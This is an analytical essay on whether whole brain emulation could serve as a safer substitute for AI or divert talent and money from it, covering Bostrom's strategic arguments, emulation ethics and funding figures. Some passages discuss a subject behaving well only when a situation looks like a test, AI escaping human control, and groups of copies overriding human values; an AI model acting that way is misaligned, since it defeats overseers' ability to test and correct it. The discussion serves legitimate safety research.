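# Brain emulation as a substitute for AI: could it slow AI development?

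## Brain emulation, AI and the idea of a safer substitute

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a human brain and running a working model of it on a computer. Older writing calls it "uploading". If it succeeded, the model would have the person's memories and would think and decide as that person does. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human. Most of the scientists working towards it want to learn how circuits of neurons produce memory and perception, or to test treatments for brain disease on a model before trying them on patients.

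Some writers on AI risk are interested in emulation for another reason. They worry that human-level AI (AGI), which could do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, may turn out to have goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. An emulated person would at least start with human values. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, describes the hopes that emulation might offer a safer route to the same powerful technology and that it might multiply the number of trusted human minds available during a dangerous period. Some people also hope that a serious emulation effort would slow AI development now by pulling researchers and money out of it.

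### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes emulation as one-to-one modelling of the function of an entire brain. By this definition, a program that imitates a person but contains nothing corresponding to the person's brain is not an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, from an emulation, which gives those outputs because it implements the same internal chain of causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

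Their example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none. By the same distinction, some impressive work in neuroscience doesn't count as emulation. Networks of much simplified neurons, approaching the human brain in size, have already run on large computer clusters. Their activity may resemble a brain's, but nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, so they don't model any particular person's brain.

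Researchers don't yet know how much detail a brain emulation would need. Modelling neurons and their connections might be enough, or the model might also need the brain's supporting cells, hormones and many chemical signals. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a computer could not run a model of an individual brain that behaves indistinguishably from the original. This claim concerns what is possible in principle and gives no timeline.

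Building an emulation takes three kinds of work, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also sets out for general readers:

- Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain, to learn how the cells behave and to have something against which to check the model.
- They map the wiring after death, by preserving the brain, cutting or expanding the tissue and imaging it finely enough to see each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another); the resulting map is a connectome.
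- They build a computer model that combines the wiring with the recorded behaviour, connect it to a real or virtual body, and test whether it acts as the original did.

The model also needs update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to weeks. Learning depends on these rules, and without them the model's neurons and synapses would stay as they were when the brain was scanned.

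Work that stops short of emulating a whole person can still yield a partial emulation, which is a model, or the knowledge needed to build one, that reproduces some of what makes a brain capable. Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, uses principles from the brain without copying any individual's brain. For example, an engineer might build a learning rule from the cortex into a new kind of chip. Synthetic AI, such as today's large language models, is designed and trained without copying a brain. The border between brain-inspired and synthetic AI is a little fuzzy, since artificial neural networks took their name and first ideas from biology, but a language model's abilities come from its training data, not from a brain scan. This fuzziness matters because people building the other kinds of AI may end up using the results of a half-finished emulation project.

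### Putting technologies in a safer order

The proposal to develop emulation for safety's sake is a case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and commercially attractive, the world probably cannot prevent somebody from developing it. But people do have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines and diagnostics should advance faster than biological weapons.

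The same passage mentions emulation as an aside. Bostrom wanted superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) to arrive early because it could help with other dangers, and he saw little safety benefit in having advanced nanotechnology first. The main possible exception was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so it would be better to have it first if it matters that superintelligence comes from uploaded humans rather than AI. He discussed emulation at much greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

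Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that this passage counts work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and suspects that few people would agree today. He also reports that well-informed people disagree about whether a brain-computer interface makes the world safer, and that each side finds its own answer obvious. Emulation is at least as hard to classify. Nielsen objects to the dismissal of bans because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. He notes that public opposition seems to have delayed some kinds of nuclear technology despite their commercial promise. If he is right, advancing a substitute is not the only option left and has to be weighed against restricting AI directly.

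Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. Under this principle, funders and governments should look at a whole portfolio of technologies, identify where one reduces the risk from another, and change their relative timing accordingly. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, followed in 2024.

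In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues define three kinds of risk-reducing technology. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, such as carbon capture at a coal-fired power station. A defensive technology protects against the effects of the risky one without changing it, such as encryption that a quantum computer cannot break. A substitute technology provides similar benefits at less risk, and the usual example is solar power in place of fossil fuel. In these terms, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend is a safety technology for AI, while brain emulation would be a substitute.

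That last conclusion appears in neither the paper's abstract nor its authors' summary. Both name AI, alongside synthetic biology, as a field where the principle may be promising, but neither mentions emulation. The omission is more striking in Sandberg's own chapter, which draws on the paper and is also called *Differential Technology Development*, because he wrote the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation with Bostrom. The chapter's discussion of AI recommends faster progress on AI safety methods and does not mention emulation. It is reasonable to classify emulation as a substitute for AI, but that classification comes from other people.

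Emulation only partly fits Sandberg's criteria for when the approach works. He thinks it works best for a technology that is understudied, that research funding can speed up, and that affects the risk directly. Emulation is understudied, and more money would buy more microscopes and recordings. But Sandberg also warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are hard to predict, and a human emulation would be about as general-purpose as a technology can be. He prefers cases where researchers improve an existing technical core, which human emulation does not yet have.

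### What low-emission energy shows about substitutes

Sandbrink and colleagues open their abstract with low-emission energy as a case where governments deliberately advanced a safer technology to displace a harmful one, with some success. Whether emulation could similarly displace AI depends partly on whether it shares the conditions that made this possible.

Solar power can substitute for coal because both supply electricity, although solar panels need storage or backup at night. To substitute for AI in the same way, brain emulations would have to do the cognitive work people want from AI, such as coding, analysis, translation and research. An emulation of a skilled programmer could presumably write code, but an emulated mouse could not, and neither could a human emulation that ran correctly for only a few seconds.

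A safer substitute also needs a price that buyers will accept. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2023) argues that clean energy can spread worldwide only if users can adopt it with little or no extra cost or loss of performance, and that much of it fails this test. Dugoua and Joailly (2026) are more optimistic, but they compare the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide with the damage the tonne would do, for which they cite a mean estimate of about $185 and a range from $44 to $413. For solar, wind and electric vehicles, the cost is often below the bottom of that range, so society gains from the switch, though the buyer may not. A company choosing between an AI system and an emulation would be in the buyer's position. It would compare the price of an hour's work, and the reduction in risk to everyone else would not affect what it paid unless a government intervened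 with a tax, a subsidy or a rule.

Solar power became cheaper as manufacturers sold more panels. Sandberg cites Swanson's law, the observation that the price of solar modules falls about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Ten doublings cut the price by almost nine-tenths. This process depends on having something to sell at every stage, and even an expensive early panel produces electricity. It is hard to see what an emulation project would sell before it is complete. Its intermediate products are maps, recordings and models of small animals, which scientists value but which do none of the work that customers want from AI.

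A substitute may also arrive too late to displace an established rival. *Unlocking Clean Energy*, in the policy journal Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of the light-water reactor. Because American military and regulatory policy favoured this design early on, newer and possibly safer designs now face nearly insurmountable barriers. Sandbrink and colleagues hold, however, that their approach can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies. Energy is a good example, because damage from emissions accumulates and each coal plant that closes helps. Whether the same is true of AI depends on the kind of harm. If harm builds up gradually as AI spreads through the economy, a late substitute could still reduce it. If the main danger comes with the first AI system that escapes human control, an emulation that arrives a year later is no use as a substitute.

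The last condition is that the substitute must not improve the thing it is supposed to replace. People rarely state this condition for energy because it is so easily met. Cheaper solar cells do not make coal plants more powerful. Emulation and AI are much more closely related, since both aim to get intelligent behaviour out of a computer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that finishing an emulation would be very good for humanity, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad, because the partial results would make AI more capable. This is probably the most serious difference between emulation and clean energy as substitutes.

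All four conditions assume that the substitute is the safer technology. That needs checking even in energy. *The low-carbon risk society* (2024) examines twelve risk trade-offs for solar power, twelve for electric vehicles and twelve for retrofitting buildings. An emulated human who can be copied and sped up would bring dangers that solar power does not.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

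People who favour emulation as a response to AI risk often conflate two claims. The order claim is that emulation could arrive before human-level AI, and that this would reduce risk. The diversion claim is that advancing emulation would slow AI development by drawing talent and investment away from it.

Suppose a government pays for a large emulation programme with new money and staffs it with microscopists and neuroscientists who would never have worked on AI. AI companies carry on as before but run into technical obstacles that take decades to overcome, and emulation arrives first. If the world is safer as a result, the order claim was right, though the programme did nothing to slow AI. Now suppose instead that emulation becomes fashionable, and for ten years it attracts some of the best machine-learning researchers and several billion dollars that would otherwise have gone to AI laboratories.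 No emulation ever works, but human-level AI arrives two years later than it would have done. In this case the diversion claim was right and the order claim was wrong, and whether the diversion was worthwhile depends on how people used the two years.

The claims can also work against each other. Zanichelli and colleagues consider further improvement in AI essential for mapping mammalian brains, because software does most of the tracing of neurons through the images. A programme that slowed AI might therefore slow emulation too. Diverting resources from AI also faces a political difficulty. Sandberg expects funders to welcome the promotion of safer technologies, since it opens new sources of money and takes nothing from anyone, but he expects the approach to fail where the parties see a zero-sum contest. Diversion is meant to take resources from AI, so an emulation programme that everyone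 is happy to fund may be one that leaves those resources in place.

Whether emulation could serve as a substitute for AI, or at least as a brake on it, then depends on the answers to five questions:

- Could emulation arrive before human-level AI, either on present trends or with far more money?
- What would an emulation cost to run, compared with an AI system that does the same work?
- Would the people and money that went into emulation otherwise have gone into AI, and in large enough amounts to matter?
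- How much of what emulation researchers learn would make AI more capable, and would that happen before a complete emulation existed?
- Would a world with emulations be safer, including at the second transition, when somebody in that world goes on to build more capable synthetic AI?

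## Strategic arguments: why reaching emulation first might reduce risk

Nobody can yet test whether the world would be safer if emulation came before human-level AI, because no human has been emulated. Supporters and critics of the idea both argue from what they expect an emulation to be like.

Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, give one of the most compact versions of the case. Anna Salamon delivered it as a talk, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published the transcript. From about 2010 other people argued along similar lines on internet forums, and Bostrom examined the question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. The case rests on four premises:

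- An emulation starts with the motives of the person it copies.
- People already know what humans can do and how they go wrong, so they can predict an emulation better than an unfamiliar AI.
- Researchers can test an emulation as often as they like, starting each time from the same saved state.
- Emulations could help to control the more capable AI that would come later.

### Human motives and familiar abilities

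A faithful emulation would keep the original person's character, including any concern for others. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) concludes that the choice of the first person to upload therefore matters a great deal for safety. Supporters of emulation add that a project could choose people with a long record of decency, and could upload a thousand of them instead of one so that the majority could restrain any who turned out to be dangerous. The makers of a synthetic AI have no existing person's values to start from. Salamon observed that values differ starkly even among animals, and that the range of possible machine values seems much larger.

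Some supporters go further and argue that emulation developers would have less room to sacrifice safety for speed. A company in a hurry can release a synthetic AI that does its job well but has badly chosen goals. An emulation accurate enough to work at all, they say, would already have motives close to those of the original person.

Bostrom doubts that reaching emulation first would reduce risk. Katja Grace's summary of his chapter for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 27*, lists the objection that copying human values might take higher fidelity than making an economically useful agent. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) also thought that a cruder emulation, with a "distorted human-ish mind", would probably come before a faithful one. If he is right, companies will for a time own emulations that can write software but whose motives nobody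 can vouch for, and at least one company would probably use them rather than wait for faithful ones.

The second premise relies on our experience of predicting other people. We know roughly how fast a person can learn and how anger or fatigue affects judgement. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that this experience might make emulations easier to interpret than other human-level AI, and so make unintended behaviour easier to prevent. Bostrom objects, in Grace's summary, that we have much less idea how a modified emulation would behave. He also points out that engineers can carefully design an AI to be understandable.

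The point about careful design is weaker now than it was in 2014, because developers train large language models on data rather than designing their inner workings by hand. But Bostrom describes emulation as needing very sophisticated technology and no deep theoretical breakthrough, so a team could also succeed at emulation without understanding what it had built. In the same article, he calls brute-force approaches to AI undesirable for this reason. Emulation avoids this objection only to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

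Emulation should also be easier to see coming. Researchers would very likely emulate a roundworm long before a human, and 80,000 Hours expects this to give society some time to prepare. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats Bostrom's argument that, unlike emulation, other routes to human-level AI could speed up enormously after a scientific insight. This seems right about the early stages, but the last stage could still be abrupt. A nearly correct emulation may do no useful work, while the owners of a correct one could copy it onto every suitable computer they had.

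In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also considers whether emulation would lead to a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. He offers two possible reasons, though neither convinces him. Emulations use computers less efficiently than a synthetic AI could, so the first ones might have less spare hardware to expand into. They might also surpass humanity only in speed and numbers, not in quality of thought. A slow take-off would give people more time to respond, but Bostrom counts it as a drawback that it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several powers compete and none can impose rules on the others.

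### Repeated testing and help with later AI

Anyone who runs an emulation can save its state, test it, and restart it from the same point. A researcher could offer a bribe to a hundred copies of the same person, each in a different way, and no copy would know about the others. The operator could also start the emulation from the same well-rested state every morning, which would limit how much its views could change. Salamon and Shulman think that repeated testing, together with carefully restricted roles, could make emulations more predictable than individual humans have ever been.

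Salamon compared this arrangement to the panopticon, a prison in which the guards can watch any inmate at any time, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. The method is also technically limited, because testers can only try the situations they think of, and an intelligent subject who knows that such tests exist has a reason to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test.

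The fourth premise is a stronger claim. Salamon used the example of the atomic bomb, where she estimated that the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If a country with a four-year lead had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, they would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety before the rival caught up. This assumes that hardware can run emulations at that speed, and that the leader spends the time on safety rather than on building something dangerous.

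If emulations speed up whenever computers do, computers do not get faster relative to the emulations' thinking. Emulated researchers would therefore find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with than today's researchers do, whose brains stay the same while machines improve every year.

Supporters on the forums tend to suggest more ordinary uses, such as having digital people check the output of AI systems at a scale that biological humans could never match. Digital people would also want strong security in data centres, because a thief could hold a stolen copy of a person captive on a private server. The same security would make it harder for a hostile AI to obtain computing power. Supporters also expect less demand for synthetic AI once emulations do much of the work that people want from it. They acknowledge, however, that an economy full of emulated workers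 would probably grow much faster, so even a smaller share of it spent on AI could exceed today's spending.

### Would an emulated person be trustworthy?

These arguments depend on the copy being accurate. Drugs and genetic variants give some idea of what small errors might do. SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT seems to affect cognitive style. These are slight chemical differences in brains with otherwise normal wiring. Yet people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak.

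These observations suggest that an emulation with the right wiring and slightly wrong update rules would be coherent and resemble the original, but would learn differently and have different moods. It might be like a person on an untested drug. This kind of error is bad for safety because it could go unnoticed. An incoherent emulation fails immediately and visibly, but a slightly altered one could still convince the original person's family in an interview.

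James Miller, in *Singularity Rising* (2012), is more optimistic because brains are so robust. He argues that if you hit a man, infected his brain with parasites or fed him a great deal of strange information, he would probably still think much as he did before. Evolution would have favored brains that stay sane in unfamiliar conditions. Other defenders observe that people can lose much of their sensation and movement without losing their sanity. Miller concedes, however, that moving a mind to a computer might introduce changes that brains never evolved to withstand. His examples also show mainly that a damaged brain goes on thinking. The order claim requires that it also go on caring about the same things, which a person can stop doing while still being able to think.

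Repeated testing is probably the better reply. Every copy would contain the same error, so researchers could look for it as many times as they liked and compare the emulation's behaviour with recordings of the living person. This would catch errors that show within hours or days. A change in character that takes years to appear would take years of subjective time to find, and the testers would then have to decide whether the copying had caused it or the person would have changed anyway.

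Even a perfect copy of a person would face situations that the original never did. 80,000 Hours notes that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not survive in an alien digital environment. Nobody has ever been able to make ten thousand copies of himself, so we have no record of how decent people would use that ability. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Human conspiracies often fail because the conspirators want different things. A group of copies would have much less of this problem, and Shulman thinks that its greater abilities and coordination could raise the risk that it overrides human values.

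He also sees a benefit, since groups like this could make global coordination problems easier to solve. Which effect would be larger presumably depends on who gets copied and who controls the hardware. Ageing and death have limited every human ruler so far but would not limit an emulated one. For this reason, 80,000 Hours worries that digital people could lock in a set of values for a very long time, and in the worst case a stable totalitarian regime. The usual answer is to upload a large and varied group, but this works only if no member can quietly obtain far more computing power than the rest.

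Values might also change after the upload. A brain has no separate modules for a programmer to improve, and Salamon compared it to "spaghetti code", but she added that we can try variations just as evolution can. Somebody could make thousands of altered copies of an emulation, test their intelligence, keep the best and repeat. Because nobody knows how a brain stores its values, selecting for intelligence could change them without anyone noticing. Most random alterations would do damage, so the procedure would also create many broken minds, and a person willing to do this to copies of himself is probably not the cautious person the safety argument relies on.

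Defenders reply that rapid self-improvement should be harder for an emulation than for a synthetic AI because brains are messy, which leaves more time to notice trouble. They add that the people in charge could enhance emulations slowly, with long pauses, so that each slightly cleverer generation could work out how to prevent further drift before the next enhancement. Slow enhancement needs strict regulation or a single owner, because any competitor who skipped the pauses would gain an advantage. Salamon and Shulman point to a related danger that doesn't involve brain editing. In a competitive market for emulated labour, the copies that earn the most would multiply, and the things people value about being human could disappear because they do not add to output.

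None of these problems alone refutes the claim that reaching emulation first would reduce risk. As *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out, simulations of this kind need only be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement. A copied human with an altered personality and great power is frightening, but someone who expects synthetic AI to have no regard for people may reasonably prefer it. Emulation looks much less favourable to someone who thinks developers have a fair chance of giving synthetic AI decent goals.

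### The suffering of emulations as a cost of the strategy

Emulations might be people who can suffer. If so, anyone planning to create them to make everyone else safer has to consider what happens to them.

*Replication Ethics* (2017) warns that a working emulation of a human brain would not necessarily be conscious. Its consciousness would follow only under functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. Even a conscious emulation would not necessarily be the same person as the original. This matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive by uploading, but less here, because a new person can suffer as much as the original.

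In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. They explore what this implies through an imagined case quite close to what advocates of reaching emulation first hope for. In it, AI causes a series of catastrophes in the 2030s, and governments ban more advanced models. By 2080, researchers see emulation as the best remaining route to human-level AI, and a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers.

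At first Emma's processing is incoherent, and later it resembles dreaming or psychosis. She becomes coherent only after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity. The engineers then deceive her into thinking she has escaped and watch what she does. When they dislike her choices, they erase her memory and adjust her parameters. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. This stage takes about ten million subjective years, or just under two years of real time. Tests on groups of copies take roughly another ten billion subjective years.

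Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her as a tool and destroys many earlier versions of her. It makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her political rights. Most of these acts are safety measures. For example, the engineers have to watch Emma in secret to find out how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching. The repeated testing that supporters of emulation list as an advantage puts her through the same ordeal many times, with a deletion after each round.

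Defenders can fairly reply that Emma is a hard case, because she is a composite of thousands of people from which the company has to build a stable mind. An accurate copy of one willing adult would start with a settled character and remember having agreed to the project, so it should need much less correction. But that applies only once the copying works, and the failed attempts along the way might be conscious too. Bradley and Saad also apply the same challenges to advanced successors of today's language models, so choosing synthetic AI does not avoid the problem entirely. It may make the problem smaller, because there are stronger grounds for suspecting consciousness in a system that closely mirrors a human brain than in a language model.

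Bradley and Saad recommend that developers not create such systems unless someone first resolves the ethical issues. This is a problem for the order claim, which needs emulation to come quickly. Some critics go further and would slow emulation research regardless of its effect on AI safety, because once emulations exist, a sadist with enough computing power could create large numbers of minds in extreme distress. Someone who accepts the order claim has to believe that the reduction in risk is worth this danger, or that the world would police its computers well enough to prevent it.

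### Bostrom's second transition

Even if emulation arrives first and nothing terrible happens, synthetic AI would still be possible, and Bostrom calls it "an ultimately more powerful form of machine intelligence". The world would therefore have to survive a second transition, from emulations to synthetic AI. Salamon and Shulman likewise describe emulation as an unstable state. If human researchers can design a human-level AI, emulated researchers can design one faster, so the period of emulations ends in synthetic AI unless someone permanently stops research.

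*Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons Bostrom gives why a second transition, from emulations to synthetic AI, might be safer than a direct move to synthetic AI from today's world. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and they would probably find it easier to control. If they were also cleverer than biological humans, they might do better work on the control problem, the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from acting against its makers' interests. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead far enough to develop AI without a rival close behind.

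These reasons make the second transition less dangerous than it would otherwise be. They do not make it free. Bostrom's conclusion is that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total is unclear once the second is added. He thinks that promoting emulation looks better to people who hold the following views:

- They are pessimistic that humans will solve the control problem.
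- They worry relatively little about the second transition, about a multipolar outcome, and about the chance that the work will produce brain-inspired AI instead.
- They expect emulation and synthetic AI to become possible at about the same time.
- They would like superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

A push for emulation can change which technology arrives first only if the race is close. If synthetic AI is far ahead, the push will fail, and if emulation is far ahead, the push is unnecessary. Bostrom says that someone confident that emulation will arrive first should avoid hastening it, because more time before superintelligence means more time to work on the control problem. Preferences about timing also depend on whose interests count. People who care only about those now alive have a reason to want advanced technology soon, because it might save many of them from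 dying. They may not want to wait for a safer order of arrival.

80,000 Hours, which adapted its discussion from Bostrom's chapter, also takes a conditional view. It thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. It isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall, partly because emulation would itself transform the world and speeding it up would bring that upheaval sooner. It has more confidence in research on how to govern emulation.

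In forum discussions in 2010, researchers working on AI risk, including Shulman, tended to agree that emulation before synthetic AI would be safer, though they thought further analysis might change their minds. They were much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of additional money. For example, work on safe AI might need a longer head start than work on governing emulations, and research on scanning and neuroscience might help AI developers before it produced an emulation.

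### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how these considerations combine. Every number here is invented to illustrate the reasoning, and none is an estimate.

Suppose that without a push for emulation, synthetic AI arrives first and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulation arrives first, the emulation transition carries a 5% risk, and the later AI transition carries an 8% risk if the world survives the first. The chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, so the total risk is 12.6%, well below 20%. But a push might fail, and its results might speed up AI in the meantime, so suppose also that a failed push raises the risk to 25%.

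Let *p* be the chance that the push succeeds. The risk with a push is then 0.126*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), and the push is worthwhile only if this is below 0.20. That requires *p* to exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.124, or about 40%. The total risk falls to 17.6% if the chance of success is 60%, but rises to 23.8% if it is 10%, even though emulation itself is equally safe in both cases.

The required chance of success is very sensitive to the other numbers. The table varies the risk of the later AI transition and the harm done by a failed push, while holding the 20% and 5% figures fixed.

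| Risk of the later AI transition | Total risk if emulation comes first | Success needed if a failed push leaves 25% risk | Success needed if a failed push leaves 21% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.6% | about 40% | about 12% |
| 15% | 19.25% | about 87% | about 57% |
| 16% | 20.2% | no chance is high enough | no chance is high enough |

Pushing for emulation first is a reasonable gamble when the later risk is 8%. At 15%, it is worthwhile only if the push is almost certain to succeed, even though 15% is still lower than the 20% risk of going straight to synthetic AI. At 16%, even a successful push would not reduce risk, because the two transitions together are more dangerous than the direct route. The last column shows that the case for pushing also depends heavily on how much harm a failed push does. If failure does almost no harm, a push can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to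 succeed.

Many specialists would expect a low chance of success. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that a recent workshop identified emulation as potentially the most impactful of the neuroscience-based approaches to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. In this example's terms, emulation offers a large drop in risk but a small *p*. Whether it is a good bet depends almost entirely on how much harm a failure does.

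The example also includes only catastrophes, so ten billion subjective years of Emma's distress would not change any figure in the table. It allows only complete success or failure, but an emulation might arrive in time in the distorted form that Bostrom expects, and the 5% would then be much too low. It also omits the option of spending the same money on AI safety, which might have reduced the 20% directly.

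Strategic reasoning can identify which probabilities matter and sometimes whether a consideration should raise or lower them, but it can't supply the probabilities themselves. Bostrom has good reasons for thinking that a world of emulations would handle synthetic AI better than ours would, but they don't establish whether the remaining risk is 8% or 15%, and the conclusion in the example depends on which it is. Two careful people can therefore accept all his arguments and still disagree about whether to fund emulation. Grace included a warning about brittle arguments in her summary because the chapter contains so many detailed lines of reasoning.

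Researchers can study the cost of scanning, the state of the animal models and the past influence of neuroscience on AI to help estimate how likely a push for emulation is to succeed and how much harm it would do if it failed. The risks of the two transitions are harder to estimate because they depend on how copied people would behave in a society that has never existed, so there is very little to measure.

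## Funding and workforce figures: would emulation draw people and money away from AI?

The diversion claim is easier to check than the order claim, because budgets and jobs leave records.

### Who makes the claim

Few writers explicitly claim that emulation would draw people and money away from AI. Most advocates of emulation base their case on which technology arrives first. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, is typical. It considers speeding up emulation so that software with human values exists by the time unsafe AI might otherwise arrive. The strategy has three conditions, none of which requires AI researchers to change jobs: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and the speed-up must not create other risks or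 ethical problems.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts moving people and funding from risky AI work to other projects as one way to slow AI. But the projects she has in mind are mostly other AI research, such as developing theory before building larger systems. In her example, people move because they have become worried about very large models, not because emulation appeals to them.

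The closest thing to an explicit argument that emulation would draw people and money away from AI is about human intelligence amplification, which means making people much cleverer, for example through genetics. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) defends amplification and argues that people want human-level AI mainly for benefits such as cures, longer lives, cheap energy and good films. If millions of very gifted humans were already supplying these, there would be less reason to gamble on AI, and people who wanted to build it for other reasons would find it harder to justify in public. With emulated humans in place of gifted ones, this becomes an argument that emulation would reduce demand for AI.

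tsvibt also has a suggestion about talent. Some very clever children grow up with too few peers, and are later drawn to AI because it is an ambitious project they can pursue without many collaborators or anyone's permission. With more company they might do science together instead. An exciting emulation field could perhaps offer the same people another outlet. tsvibt calls this idea quite speculative, and accepts as valid the objection that many of the extra clever people would go to work on AI.

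Critics of the demand argument reply that developers build AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper than brilliant humans and to arrive sooner, not to make up for a shortage of geniuses. This reply seems even stronger against emulation, because emulations could reduce the demand for AI only once they worked and sold at an acceptable price, whereas the diversion claim is about slowing AI in the years before that. In forum discussions in 2010, one participant rejected diversion altogether, saying that work on slow-developing uploads doesn't slow other kinds of AI.

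A fair version of the claim would leave out demand and run roughly as follows. Emulation and AI both aim to build a machine that thinks, so they attract some of the same people and funders. If emulation looked more achievable, some of them would switch to it from AI. AI would lose whatever part of their contribution others didn't replace, and would progress more slowly from then on. The size of the effect depends on how large the emulation programme is, what fraction of its people and money comes from AI, and how much of that loss AI replaces.

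### Where the people would come from

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation. They hope to attract more, and say that in so small a community each person's arrival or departure can change the field's course. If the field grew tenfold and hired every newcomer from AI, AI would lose about 4,500 people, roughly the staff of one large AI company. That loss would be significant, particularly if those people were highly skilled.

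But an emulation programme would mostly hire people who would not otherwise have been training language models. One rough estimate is that scanning a human brain in a year would take 1,500 to 4,000 people at the peak, working on building microscopes and staining and mounting tissue. The programme would also want machine-learning engineers to trace neurons through the images, and would compete with AI companies for them. It would have to match those companies' pay or find engineers who cared enough about brains to accept less.

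Foresight Institute's list of workshop participants includes only one person affiliated with a leading AI developer, OpenAI. The rest come from universities, neurotechnology companies, non-profits and AI safety groups, or work independently. This is weak evidence of where a much larger field would recruit, because the workshop was small and invitation-only.

There is also some evidence that emulation competes with AI safety for people. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, writes in his Asimov Press essay that his main motive was at first to limit the risks of advanced AI, though he is now less sure that emulation would help. 80,000 Hours would love to see more people working on emulation, but says its readers might do even more good in one of its top-priority areas, which include preventing AI catastrophes. A reader who takes up emulation after weighing these options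 has probably turned down a job in AI safety, which takes a recruit from safety work without taking anyone from AI companies.

### Where the money would come from

Emulation's yearly funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' planned capital spending at 77% above the $410 billion of 2025. Fortune (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, and SiliconANGLE (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, report that Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans, Alphabet's to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the $725 billion total is probably a little low. If emulation receives $30 million a year, the four companies are spending about 24,000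 times as much.

The comparison is crude. The capital spending figure includes data centres that also do ordinary cloud computing, and it leaves out researchers' salaries and spending by other companies. Still, no reasonable correction would close a gap this large.

An emulation project would also probably struggle to attract this money. The four companies decide for themselves what to build, and largely pay for it from their own revenue. Venture investors can switch more easily, but a venture fund typically has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will take until the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. A company with something to sell earlier would probably be selling brain-inspired AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* names Flourish as a group that might find the brain's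 algorithms before anyone emulates a brain, so an investor who backs Flourish may be making another investment in AI.

Governments and charities are the most likely source of a large emulation budget, and their money would mostly come from elsewhere in science. For example, the US National Institutes of Health funds a programme to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 from a health research budget, so the programme probably displaces other biomedical work. Estimates of the world's spending on basic neuroscience range from about $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year, depending on what they include. Neuroscientists would therefore see a large change in their field's funding from an emulation programme of even a few hundred million dollars, though AI companies would notice almost no effect.

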